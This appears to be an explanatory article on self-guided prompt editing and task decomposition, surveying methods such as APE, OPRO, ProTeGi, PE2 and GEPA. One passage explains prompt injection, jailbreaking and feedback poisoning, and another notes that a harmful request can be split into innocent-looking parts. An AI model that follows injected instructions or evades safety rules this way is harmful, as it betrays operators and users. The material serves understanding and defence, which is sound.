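# Self-guided prompt editing by language models: task decomposition and robustness to adversarial inputs

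## Prompts, editors and adversaries: the basic notions

In self-guided prompt editing, a language model proposes changes to a prompt that it, or a copy of it, will then work under. The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, made up of instructions and often a few worked examples. In a deployed product, much of it is a system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every request. Researchers have worked on such editing since about 2022, at first to spare people the trial and error of wording prompts by hand. The edited prompts sometimes tell the model to use task decomposition, which means dividing a task into subproblems and combining the answers. An edited prompt can drift from what its designer wanted without anyone interfering, or it can go wrong because somebody tampered with the text that the editing model reads. These two kinds of failure need separate treatment.

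### Why a prompt changes behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, usually billions of them, and they do not change when the model answers a question. The model uses the weights and all the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next piece of text, then picks one, appends it and repeats. The prompt is part of that text, so a different prompt yields different probabilities from the same weights.

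Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, compare a model to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary language. The comparison is apt, except that nobody can tell what such a program will do by reading it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. One Google model solved 71.8% of them when told "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% when told "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with an instruction that combined the two. Because a prompt has to be run to find out how good it is, an editing procedure needs a way to test prompts at least as much as it needs a good writer.

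### Four roles and one update

Every editing process has four parts. The editor is the model call that proposes changes to the prompt. The target model answers using the edited prompt and may be the same model as the editor. The evaluator scores those answers and can be a test set, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a judge model or a person. The acceptance test is the rule for deciding whether a proposed edit replaces the current prompt.

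What the process tries to raise is the prompt's average score over all the questions the target model might meet. For a prompt p, a question Q and its right answer A, with f as the score of a single answer, Zhou and colleagues write this as an expectation:

s(p) = E[ f(p, Q, A) ]

Nobody can compute s(p) exactly, because the questions never run out. The evaluator estimates it from a sample, and the estimate is ŝ(p). One round of editing, with F for whatever feedback the editor receives, is then:

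p′ = Edit(p, F)

p ← p′ if ŝ(p′) > ŝ(p); otherwise p stays

An invented example may help. A shoe shop runs a chatbot on this prompt:

1. You answer questions from customers of an online shoe shop.
2. Be polite and keep your answers short.
3. Customers can return shoes within 30 days of delivery.
4. If you do not know something, ask the customer to phone us.

The shop has 20 old questions with staff-approved answers. The target model answers all 20, and the evaluator marks 14 as right. In five of the six failures, the chatbot accepted returns of shoes that the customer had worn outdoors. A model call reads these failures and writes the feedback F, noting that line 3 sets a time limit but no condition on the shoes. The editor proposes p′, in which line 3 reads "Customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery." The target model gets 17 right with p′, up from 14 with p, so p′ replaces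 p.

Five answers improved, but two that used to be right are now wrong, because the chatbot turns away customers whose shoes fell apart on the first walk. The acceptance test measures only the total, which is also weak evidence that the edit helped. If the edit were worthless and each of the seven changed answers were equally likely to improve or get worse, five or more would still improve about 23% of the time.

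*PACE* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this round. Four copies of the model answer sample questions under the current prompt, four more criticise those answers, and the editor turns the four criticisms into a new prompt. The procedure returns whichever prompt has scored highest. Starting from middling human-written prompts for 24 small language tasks, a single round raised the mean test score from 0.64 to 0.78. Starting from the best human prompts, it raised the mean only from 0.79 to 0.80. On translation from English to Spanish, a round that began from the worst human prompt lowered the test score from 0.87 to 0.83. Such drops can happen because ŝ is only an estimate. *PACE* edits and selects prompts on one set of examples and reports results on another, and the prompt that scores highest on the first set may not do so on the second.

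### Neighbouring techniques

Step-by-step reasoning does not change the prompt. The model writes intermediate steps to reach one answer and does not carry them over to the next question. An editor may discover that the prompt should ask for such steps, but adding that instruction is different from carrying out the steps.

Revising an answer resembles prompt editing, since both involve a draft, a criticism and a second draft. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, distinguishes methods that refine answers, code or plans from methods that alter a system prompt. A chatbot that corrects its reply helps one customer, whereas changing a line of its system prompt affects how it treats every later customer.

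A language model can also edit its own weights instead of its prompt. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and let it overwrite some of them without training. Its best edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. Fan and colleagues contrast this with a prompt, which they say is gone once the task ends. This applies less to a system prompt, which lasts for as long as the operator keeps sending it. Processing a system prompt with every request takes some computation, but the operator can read it and compare it line by line with earlier versions.

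### Origins

In November 2022 Zhou and colleagues introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). They gave a model five input-output pairs, had it generate instructions that could have produced them, tested those instructions on the target model and kept the highest scorer. The winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of a language-understanding benchmark. APE involved little editing. Zhou and colleagues tried asking for variations on the best instructions over several rounds, but the top score hardly improved, and they left that step out of the standard method. In September 2023 Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with repeated rounds in Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). At each step, OPRO's editor model receives the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems, and writes eight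 new instructions. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training sample rose from 60.5% at the start to 80.2% by step 107, with the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The method seems to need a capable editor. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested it with LLaMA-2 models and Gemini-Pro, reports limitations when small models do the optimizing.

Neither APE nor OPRO asks the model what went wrong. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that does, ProTeGi, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, published in May 2023, a few months before OPRO. ProTeGi collects wrong answers in groups of four and asks a model which flaws in the prompt could have caused them. A second call rewrites the prompt to fix each flaw, further calls paraphrase the results, and a limited number of tests determines which four candidates to keep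 for the next round. Across four classification tasks, the method improved on the initial prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%, but Pryzant and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they tested each task on only 150 examples. They call the written criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that guides ordinary training. The method doesn't compute a mathematical gradient, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the analogy. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) let a model edit the editing instructions as well. A mutation prompt M tells the model how to alter a task prompt P, so that P′ = LLM(M + P), and a further instruction H tells it how to alter M, so that M′ = LLM(H + M). Prompts from a population of 50 compete in pairs, and an altered copy of the winner replaces the loser. The system reached 83.9%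 on GSM8K with a prompt that amounted to the single word "SOLUTION", which a human prompt writer would probably not have tried.

### How much the model decides

These methods differ in how much they leave to the model. In APE and OPRO, the model writes the prompt wording and does little else. People provide the sample questions, the correct answers and the scoring method, and they set either the length of the search or the rule for stopping it.

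ProTeGi and PACE also use a model to diagnose failures. Labelled answers still determine whether the target model failed, but the critic's explanation of why it failed may be wrong. In the shoe shop example, a critic could have wrongly attributed the five bad answers to the request for brevity in line 2.

*Evoke* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses one instance of GPT-4 as an author that edits the prompt and another as a reviewer that scores each draft from 1 to 10 for clarity and completeness. It keeps only the highest-scoring drafts, so the model's own ratings are part of the evaluation, but it still chooses the final prompt by task accuracy on labelled examples. On one task, detecting logical fallacies, Evoke's prompt scored above 80, while APE's and the human-written one scored below 20.

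The model has the most control in self-directed editing, where it also chooses the goal, the tests and when to stop.

On this scale, Promptbreeder belongs with OPRO in the respects that matter most for control, the goal and the test. Fernando and colleagues point out in an appendix that their system never invents new ways of evaluating its prompts and relies throughout on a score that people specified. Promptbreeder is easy to misplace because its subtitle includes the phrase "self-referential self-improvement" and the model decides how to edit as well as what to write.

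A little early evidence suggests that handing more of the editing process to a model can make prompts worse. Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with AutoGPT, an open-source agent that devises its own feedback loop, giving both the same number of examples and errors. After six rounds, AutoGPT's prompts for two of the four tasks, jailbreak detection and Arabic sarcasm detection, scored lower than the prompts it had started from. The comparison tested only one agent in early 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

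### Adversarial input, prompt injection and noise

An adversarial input is text or data chosen to make a system fail. In prompt injection, one kind of adversarial input, the attacker puts instructions where the system expects data, such as in a customer's message or a web page, and the model follows them as though the operator had written them. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them. Injection is direct when it comes from the person using the system and indirect when it is in outside material that the system fetches. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules, and it doesn't depend on the model confusing data with instructions.

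Accidental noise has no author. Dong and colleagues tested it by misspelling human-written prompts at random, at a rate of 15%. The mean score on their 24 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.36, and one round of PACE brought it up to 0.71, higher than the correctly spelled originals. That is a good repair. It is weak evidence about attackers, and the reason is almost arithmetical. Write δ for a change to the text and s(δ) for the score that results:

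robustness to noise: the average of s(δ) over changes δ that occur by chance

robustness to an adversary: the minimum of s(δ) over all changes δ that the attacker can make

Over the same set of changes, a prompt's minimum performance can't exceed its average and may be far lower. An attacker needs only one misspelling that ruins the prompt, and one can exist even if the prompt survives nearly every random misspelling.

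Published tests sometimes blur the distinction between adversarial attacks and ordinary errors. Hu and colleagues altered film reviews and pairs of sentences, changing at most one character per word and four words per sentence, to see whether Evoke's prompts would make a model less sensitive to such errors. They call the changes adversarial attacks but also say they simulate real typos. The changes are adversarial only if someone selected them for the damage they did. Hu and colleagues corrupted the material that the target model had to classify, whereas Dong and colleagues corrupted the prompt.

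A prompt-editing process gives an attacker more targets than a chatbot with a fixed prompt does. The editor reads failed answers, criticism and scores, and an attacker may also tamper with these, which is called feedback poisoning. The effect can also outlast the conversation. An instruction injected into a customer's message ordinarily spoils one reply, but if the editor treats that message as an example of what customers need and writes its content into the system prompt, the instruction applies to every later customer.

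## Dividing a task into subproblems

An edited prompt can instruct the target model to divide its task, and an editor can divide the job of revising the prompt. Either way, the division has four components. A generator D turns the question Q into subproblems, and each subproblem has a solver f. The division also needs a record of which subproblems depend on which answers, and a rule C for combining the answers. If N(i) is the set of subproblems whose answers subproblem i needs, then:

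(q₁, …, qₖ) = D(Q)

aᵢ = fᵢ(qᵢ, the answers aⱼ for every j in N(i))

A = C(a₁, …, aₖ)

The dependencies between subproblems can't form a cycle, or the solvers would have nowhere to start. In a sequential division, each subproblem depends on the answer to the previous one, while in a parallel division the subproblems are independent and can all be solved at once. Many tasks mix the two, and computer scientists draw them as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), with an arrow from each subproblem to those that depend on its answer. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm of this kind for models that operate external software, with separate branches for sequential and parallel subtasks.

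### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop ordered boots for £80 and sandals for £40, with a code for 10% off. The parcel arrived 12 days ago and she has worn the boots outdoors. She asks how much she would get back if she returned everything. The shop accepts returns of unworn shoes within 30 days, so she would get back 90% of £40, which is £36.

The shop's developer could choose the subproblems in advance. The software would compare the delivery date with the limit, pick out the unworn shoes, look up what the customer paid for them and add up the amounts. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to spend more computation on an answer, lists the advantages of fixed subproblems: the model does not have to plan, its results vary less, and the designer can insert checks where models tend to make mistakes. The drawback is that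 the steps don't adapt to the request, so a customer who wants to swap her sandals for a larger size would still get a refund calculation.

In least-to-most prompting, a model divides the whole task at the start. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method (its lead author is not the Zhou of APE). In one call, the model receives some worked examples of dividing a problem, followed by the customer's question, and returns a list of questions: is the order within the time limit, which shoes are unworn, and what did she pay for those? The customer's question goes at the end of the list. The model then answers the questions in order, and each new prompt includes all the earlier questions and answers, so the £36 is already in the prompt when the model reaches the customer's question.

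A model can also divide the task step by step, writing one subproblem and waiting for the answer before choosing the next. If the parcel had arrived 40 days ago, the answer about the time limit would settle the matter and the model could stop. A model following a list written at the start would still go on to the price of the sandals. But working step by step requires a new decision after every answer, and the model can get each one wrong.

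Delegation concerns who solves the parts, so it can go with any of these arrangements. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, have a model called the decomposer write a program of the form

(f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)

where Qᵢ is a subquestion, fᵢ the handler that receives it and Aᵢ the handler's answer. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes each subquestion to its handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt. The last answer, Aₖ, is the answer to the whole. A handler can be a model call with its own examples, a further decomposer or a conventional program. For the refund, the order database would supply the dates and prices, a model call would read the message to find out which shoes the customer had worn, and a calculator would take 90% of £40. Because the decomposer sees each answer before it writes the next subquestion, decomposed prompting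 also works step by step.

Separate handlers seem to improve accuracy beyond what a good description of the steps achieves. Khot and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model to pick out the letter at a given position in each of several words and join the letters up. As a control, they wrote the entire procedure into one prompt. The separate handlers were more accurate than this control and stayed close to 100% accuracy as the number of words grew, while the single prompts became less accurate.

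Using a separate model call to extract the final answer from a worked solution raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the extra call improved the extraction of answers and not the arithmetic. The usual software looked for the words "answer is" and failed when the model had phrased its conclusion differently.

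### A planner that writes the program

In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) let a model write the controlling program as well. Their Planner, GPT-4o, reads the task and writes Python code that directs many copies of a Follower, a Llama model with about a billion parameters. For the refund, the code could loop over the pairs of shoes and call a Follower only to judge whether the customer had worn each pair. If the code crashes, the Planner receives the error message and tries again.

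The experiments concerned writing under constraints, such as a sentence with a given word in a given position. The program's central part is a step that adds a piece of text, often one word, to an unfinished answer and multiplies that answer's weight by a factor. The factor is zero if the new piece breaks a rule and small if the Follower assigns the piece a low probability. In the main version, 32 unfinished answers grow side by side, and the system repeatedly discards those with low weights and copies those with high ones. At the end it picks one at random, and the chance of picking answer i is

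Wᵢ / (W₁ + … + W₃₂)

where W is an answer's weight. The program can also change the Follower's prompt between steps, for instance by inserting a note of how much of a budget remains. That is a form of prompt editing, although the edits last for only one task.

On the sentence tasks, 81% of the answers satisfied the constraints, compared with 4% for the Follower alone and 24% for GPT-4o alone. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 95%. But the constrained sentences read badly. A judge model gave them 5.7 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 9.0 for the sentences the Follower wrote without constraints, most of which were invalid. Grand and colleagues also tested a version in which the Follower wrote whole sentences and the program only checked them, and 11% of those answers were valid. So most of the improvement came from building the constraints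 into the individual steps.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step needs the answer before it, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Errors in different steps may not be independent. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, because misreading a question spoils every step, the whole task also succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps fail on the same question, the ten 5% failure rates add up and the task succeeds only 50% of the time. The individual success rates therefore only narrow the overall rate to between 50% and 95%.

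Steps can also get harder as a task goes on. Zhou and colleagues had a GPT-3 model join the last letters of the words in a list. With least-to-most prompting, it got 94.0% of four-word lists right and 74.0% of twelve-word lists. If every added word carried the same risk of error, it would have got about 80% of the twelve-word lists right, or slightly more. With 500 lists of each length, some of that shortfall may be chance. Most of the mistakes came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining, which is probably easier to do with a longer string. Accuracy with ordinary step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning fell much further, from 84.2% to 31.8%.

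Checking the steps changes the calculation. Suppose a check catches a share c of the wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and allows one fresh attempt. A step that succeeds with probability p then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p at 0.95 and c at 0.8, this comes to about 0.988, and ten such steps succeed together about 89% of the time. But a model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, which would make c close to zero. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes systems that check intermediate answers against something outside the model, such as a database or the output of running code. These checks don't share the model's misunderstandings.

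Making the subproblems independent stops an error in one from spreading to the others. In a chain where one wrong answer ruins everything after it, an average of 7.6 of the ten answers come out right, compared with 9.5 when the subproblems are separate. This difference matters for any task that earns partial credit. Independence does not help if the final answer needs all ten, since the chance of getting them all right is still 60%.

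A designer can also have the model attempt the same subproblem several times. Taking a majority vote over three independent attempts raises a step's accuracy from 95% to 99.3% and the whole task's to 93%, but takes three times as much computation. These figures assume that the attempts don't share a mistake. If most of them give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

### What decomposition buys and costs

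*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and token use on the same tasks, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. Plan-and-solve writes a plan and carries it out in a single call. ReAct alternates between reasoning and subtasks over several calls. Plan-and-execute uses one call to write a plan and another for each subtask, and its DAG version also records which subtasks depend on which. The selector in the last row is the paper's own method.

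The table gives each method's score out of 100, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. MATH contains competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The trivia task is to write a story that includes the answers to ten trivia questions, and HotpotQA questions require information from several documents.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Trivia story | HotpotQA |
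|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.1 (106) | 17.0 (240) | 84.7 (328) | 51.5 (721) | 60.5 (1,349) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.2 (396) | 50.7 (890) | 86.3 (725) | 51.2 (816) | 63.0 (1,467) |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.7 (468) | 49.1 (974) | 84.7 (767) | 51.2 (948) | 61.9 (1,584) |
| ReAct | 91.7 (2,700) | 44.8 (5,866) | 90.1 (3,422) | 63.0 (4,966) | 53.5 (5,181) |
| Plan-and-execute | 92.3 (2,443) | 52.1 (10,521) | 83.2 (7,887) | 54.2 (18,784) | 63.2 (8,255) |
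| Plan-and-execute, DAG | 90.7 (1,943) | 48.1 (4,330) | 84.0 (3,857) | 64.1 (6,596) | 65.5 (6,600) |
| Selector | 93.6 (517) | 52.4 (2,560) | 88.6 (846) | 55.7 (1,462) | 65.3 (1,640) |

On GSM8K, plan-and-execute used about six times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning and was slightly less accurate. On the harder MATH problems, it used nearly twelve times as many tokens and was only 1.4 points more accurate. That is about eight more correct answers out of 617, and a different choice of problems could easily erase the difference.

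On the trivia story task, the DAG plan scored 64.1 against 51.2 for step-by-step reasoning, but it used about eight times as many tokens. The ten questions are unrelated, so separate calls can answer them before another call writes the story. The linear plan made about twice as many calls as the DAG plan, used nearly three times as many tokens and scored ten points lower. Whether a task has separable parts seems to matter more here than how difficult it is. Dividing a task in a way that doesn't suit it can even lower the score. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored seven points below a direct answer.

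The selector is meant to gain the benefit of decomposition without always using the extra computation. One model call picks a method for the question, and another rates the solution from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system switches methods, up to a limit of three. This worked well on most of the tasks, but on the trivia story it scored more than eight points below the DAG plan, so many answers must have passed the rating that a method using more computation would have improved.

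These results fit with earlier results from least-to-most prompting. Zhou and colleagues used that method to raise GSM8K accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The gain came mainly from problems that take at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. On two-step problems, the method was two points worse than step-by-step reasoning. It did far better on SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that require longer action sequences than the benchmark's training examples do, its accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for step-by-step reasoning. SCAN commands are easy to divide because they have a regular grammar.

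Whether dividing a task is harder than solving its parts may depend on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the subproblems, their model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. This suggests that dividing is the hard part, although a person who writes the right subproblems has also done much of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues paired models of three sizes on MATH and found that using a larger model to solve the subproblems helped more than using a larger model to plan. Both findings can be true, because the parts of a grade-school problem in GSM8K are simple sums, whereas the parts of a competition problem in MATH may still be hard.

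Many models newer than GPT-4o-mini (2024) are trained to reason at length before they answer. Xu and colleagues found that one open reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, often did not divide tasks well without prompting. In long conversations that required outside tools, its reasoning contained little decomposition and a great deal of second-guessing, a pattern they call "lazy reasoning". Accuracy fell as they combined more subtasks into one request, and rose when they gave the model an explicit division of the task.

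One model was trained first on its own solutions to divided tasks and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Its accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, a test of tool use, rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning without the divided solutions lowered it to 26.8%. The 40,000 training examples also gave the model a lot of practice with tools, so dividing tasks may not account for all of the improvement.

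### How a division goes wrong

In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B successfully divided 73.8% of tool-use tasks into subproblems without help, and 93.2% when given a correct solution and some examples. The lower figure is more realistic, because someone who already has the correct solution rarely needs to divide the task.

A division may leave out a subproblem. If the chatbot never asks which shoes the customer has worn, it will offer her £108 for both pairs. Checking its answers one by one will not reveal the mistake, because each of them is correct. A division may also include an irrelevant subproblem, such as whether the sandals are still in stock. This wastes a call, and the combining step may work the answer into the reply. The survey by Yang and colleagues reports both faults in divisions made by models.

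Wrong dependencies are harder to spot. Suppose the plan treats "which shoes are unworn?" and "what did she pay for the unworn shoes?" as independent, so both are solved at the same time. The solver that looks up the price then has to guess which pair is meant. A combining rule can also put correct answers together in the wrong order. Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands in its main SCAN test, and in seven of them the model treated "after" as "and". In the example Zhou and colleagues describe, it translated both halves of the command correctly but put them in the wrong order.

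The most awkward fault occurs when a constraint applies to the whole task but is missing from every subproblem. Suppose the discount code is valid only for orders of at least £100. When the customer returns the sandals, she is left with only the £80 boots and loses the discount. She paid £108, so the shop owes her £28, not £36. The answers about the date, the condition of the shoes and the price paid are all correct, but the £36 refund is £8 too high.

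One remedy is to make the constraint its own subproblem. Another is to keep a running record available to every step. In one program that Grand and colleagues show, the Follower writes a list of gifts within a budget. After each gift, the program subtracts the price, gives the Follower the remaining balance and discards any list that is over budget.

A program can include the constraint and still divide the task in the wrong places. When a sentence had to include certain words, the Planner tended to write programs that generated one word per step. The required words were improbable at the point where they appeared, so the system discarded the candidates that contained them, and increasing the number of candidates beyond eight made the results worse. A step that continued until it reached a required word would have avoided this, but the Planner kept writing one-word steps even when given an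 expert's program as an example.

Safety rules also often apply to a request as a whole, so someone may split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. An editor that revises a prompt section by section can similarly lose a constraint that applies to the whole prompt.

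## From subproblems to edits of the prompt

A model that edits a prompt can divide the user's task, the work of editing, or the text of the prompt. These are easy to confuse because "step by step" can describe any of them, but dividing each one leads to a different kind of edit.

If the editor divides the user's task into steps, it writes them into the prompt. For example, it might add a list of steps for working out a refund to the shoe shop's prompt. The editor writes this list once and the target model follows it for every later customer, whereas in least-to-most prompting a model writes a new list for every question.

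Editing a prompt means finding failures, explaining them, locating the instruction responsible, proposing a change and testing it. An editor that works through these stages in order may still produce a prompt with no steps in it. In the shop's case, the edit added only the word "unworn". Each stage depends on the one before, so errors accumulate, and the acceptance test has to reject the bad edits that result.

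A prompt also has parts, such as the role, constraints, steps and output format. An editor that treats them separately can replace one without changing the others.

### PE2: a checklist for the editor

ProTeGi gave its editor only brief instructions. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) argued in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* that diagnosing a faulty prompt takes careful reasoning and that the editor needs more guidance. Their method, PE2, splits editing into parts. Its results are dated because OpenAI has since withdrawn its main target, the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003.

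PE2 starts with one or more prompts, a set of labelled training examples and a separate labelled set for choosing between prompts. The editor is GPT-4, which follows its own prompt, called a meta-prompt. The meta-prompt first describes the editor's two steps, which are to inspect the current prompt alongside some examples and then write a better one. It also specifies where the prompt will appear, since some prompts go before the input ("Translate English to French") and others go after it ("Let's think step by step"). Finally, it contains a template of questions for the editor to answer about whether the prompt describes the task correctly, whether it needs editing and, if so, what should change.

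In each round, PE2 takes the four best prompts found so far and draws four batches of failures for each. For each batch, the editor works through the template and writes one new prompt. This produces 16 new prompts per round and 48 over three rounds. PE2 then selects the one with the highest accuracy on the selection set.

PE2 started from the prompt "Let's think step by step" and raised accuracy from 86.0% to 92.3% on MultiArith and from 60.9% to 64.0% on GSM8K. ProTeGi, with the same models and search budget, reached 88.5% and 63.1%, so PE2's lead on GSM8K was slight. Removing the template of questions lowered accuracy on the selection set by five points on MultiArith and seven on GSM8K. Removing the description of the layout lowered it by five points on GSM8K but raised it by one on MultiArith, so the evidence for that component is mixed.

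On some tasks, dividing the work of editing led the editor to divide the user's task as well. One task was to pick the film most similar to several others. After one round, the prompt listed genre, plot and style for the target model to consider, and accuracy on the selection set rose from 58% to 74%. A further round extended the list to include directors, actors and release period, and accuracy reached 82%. The editor came up with these criteria itself. They divide the task only loosely, since the target model still has to decide how to weigh them.

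The editor can also find steps that fit the examples for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues gave it sums in base 8 without mentioning the base. It wrote a rule that adds 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 50, and 22 otherwise. This gives the right answer for 5 + 6, which is 13 in base 8, but gives 5 for 1 + 2. Even so, models using such rules got 37% of the test sums right, compared with 17% for a prompt that specified base-8 addition, or 28% after PE2 had edited that prompt. An acceptance test based on accuracy would therefore select the false rule over a true description of the task.

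### GEPA: editing a system of prompts

Many later systems make several model calls, each with its own prompt. In a system for answering HotpotQA questions, for example, one call summarises the documents from a first search and another writes the query for a second search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto), a method for editing all the prompts in such a system. They refer to each model call with its own prompt as a module, and to each scored run of the whole system as a rollout.

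GEPA takes the system with its starting prompts, a set of training examples, a metric that scores answers from 0 to 1, and a limit on rollouts. It also needs a feedback function, which returns some text along with the score, such as the error message from a program that failed to compile. It splits the training examples into a feedback set, which the editor learns from, and a selection set, which supplies only scores. The loop then runs as follows:

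1. Choose a candidate from the pool. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system, and at first the pool contains only the starting one.
2. Choose one module, taking each in turn.
3. Run the system on a small batch from the feedback set, recording the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
4. Show the editor the module's prompt, the record, the scores and the feedback, and have it write a new prompt for that module.
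5. Run the system on the same batch with the new prompt, and discard the edit unless the average score rises.
6. Score the new candidate on the selection set and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

To choose which candidate to edit, GEPA first finds the candidates with the highest score on each example in the selection set. It drops any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score, including ties.

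Suppose prompt A answers 17 of the shoe shop's 20 questions correctly. Prompt B answers only 12, but they include the three that A gets wrong. Prompt C answers 10, all of which A also gets right, so GEPA drops C. It then picks A with probability 17/29 and B with probability 12/29, or about 41%. If GEPA always edited the best prompt, it would never return to B, even though B's wording may show how to fix A's three failures.

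Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. The starting prompts averaged 48.8. Always editing the best candidate raised the average to 54.9, keeping the top four (ProTeGi's approach) raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, always editing the best candidate produced a prompt that scored more than six points below the starting one.

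With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score across all six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9. It used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, not counting the editor's own calls. Reinforcement learning scored higher on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad, which also revises prompts using written criticism, reached 59.1.

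The edits can be long. For the second search in HotpotQA, the starting prompt was one line asking for a query based on the question and the summary. GEPA's version has several headed sections and explains that the query should target what the first search missed. In one of its examples, a document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region. The system's designers had already divided the task by adding a second search, and the editor inferred the purpose of that search.

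Such instructions may carry over to other models better than the short cues of 2023. Ye and colleagues found that PE2's prompts did not transfer consistently to other models. But prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B, used unedited, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by nine points. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the length and detail of the prompts are only one possible explanation for the difference.

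### Editing one part of a prompt

GEPA rewrites one module's prompt but may change everything in it. Sharma and Henley (2026), in *Modular Prompt Optimization*, divide the text more finely. Their method, MPO, gives every prompt the same five sections: system role, relevant context, task details, constraints and output format. For section k of prompt p, a critic model C writes a suggested improvement, which the method appends to the section. Another model call, D, then removes repetition:

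Δsₖ = C(sₖ, the rest of p)

sₖ ← D(sₖ + Δsₖ)

MPO takes as input a prompt and the models that act as critic, remove repetition and serve as the target. In each round, it revises all five sections and reassembles the prompt. It has no acceptance test, since it doesn't compare the new prompt's score with the old one's. Sharma and Henley leave automatic validation and stopping to future work.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, MPO raised the accuracy of a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters from 75.0% to 79.1%. TextGrad reached 75.6%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, MPO raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%, while TextGrad lowered it slightly. With MPO, a Mistral model gained 2.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 on MMLU. Mistral's MMLU gain is about 24 more correct answers out of 1,400, which could be chance.

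The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sections, because MPO and TextGrad differ in other ways. MPO's formula also doesn't give the critic any failed answers, so the critic can improve a section that looks vague, but it has no direct evidence of what went wrong. The method adds text and removes only repetition, so it has no clear way to delete a bad instruction. If the shop's prompt gave the wrong time limit for returns, the critic could add the right one, but the prompt would then contain both limits.

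*COEVO* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of the target model to choose which part of the prompt to edit and what kind of edit to make. It also trains the model's weights with reinforcement learning as the prompt changes. Its inputs are a model, training tasks with a reward, and a prompt with two parts. A fixed part holds the task description, tool rules and output format. The other part, the scaffold, contains advice on strategy, which COEVO splits into sentences.

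After every five training steps, COEVO looks at two quantities. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens v, averaged over its answers:

H = average of [ −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v) ]

The first quantity is low when the model nearly always favours one continuation. The second is the attention that the model's answer gives to each sentence of the scaffold, divided by the sentence's length. Attention is the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. COEVO compares both quantities with their averages over training so far and uses the result to choose the edit.

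| Entropy | Attention to the sentence | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Expand: add another strategy |
| Low | High | Relax: turn a requirement into a suggestion |
| High | Low | Clarify: state the aim and when it applies |
| High | High | Consolidate: merge overlapping advice |

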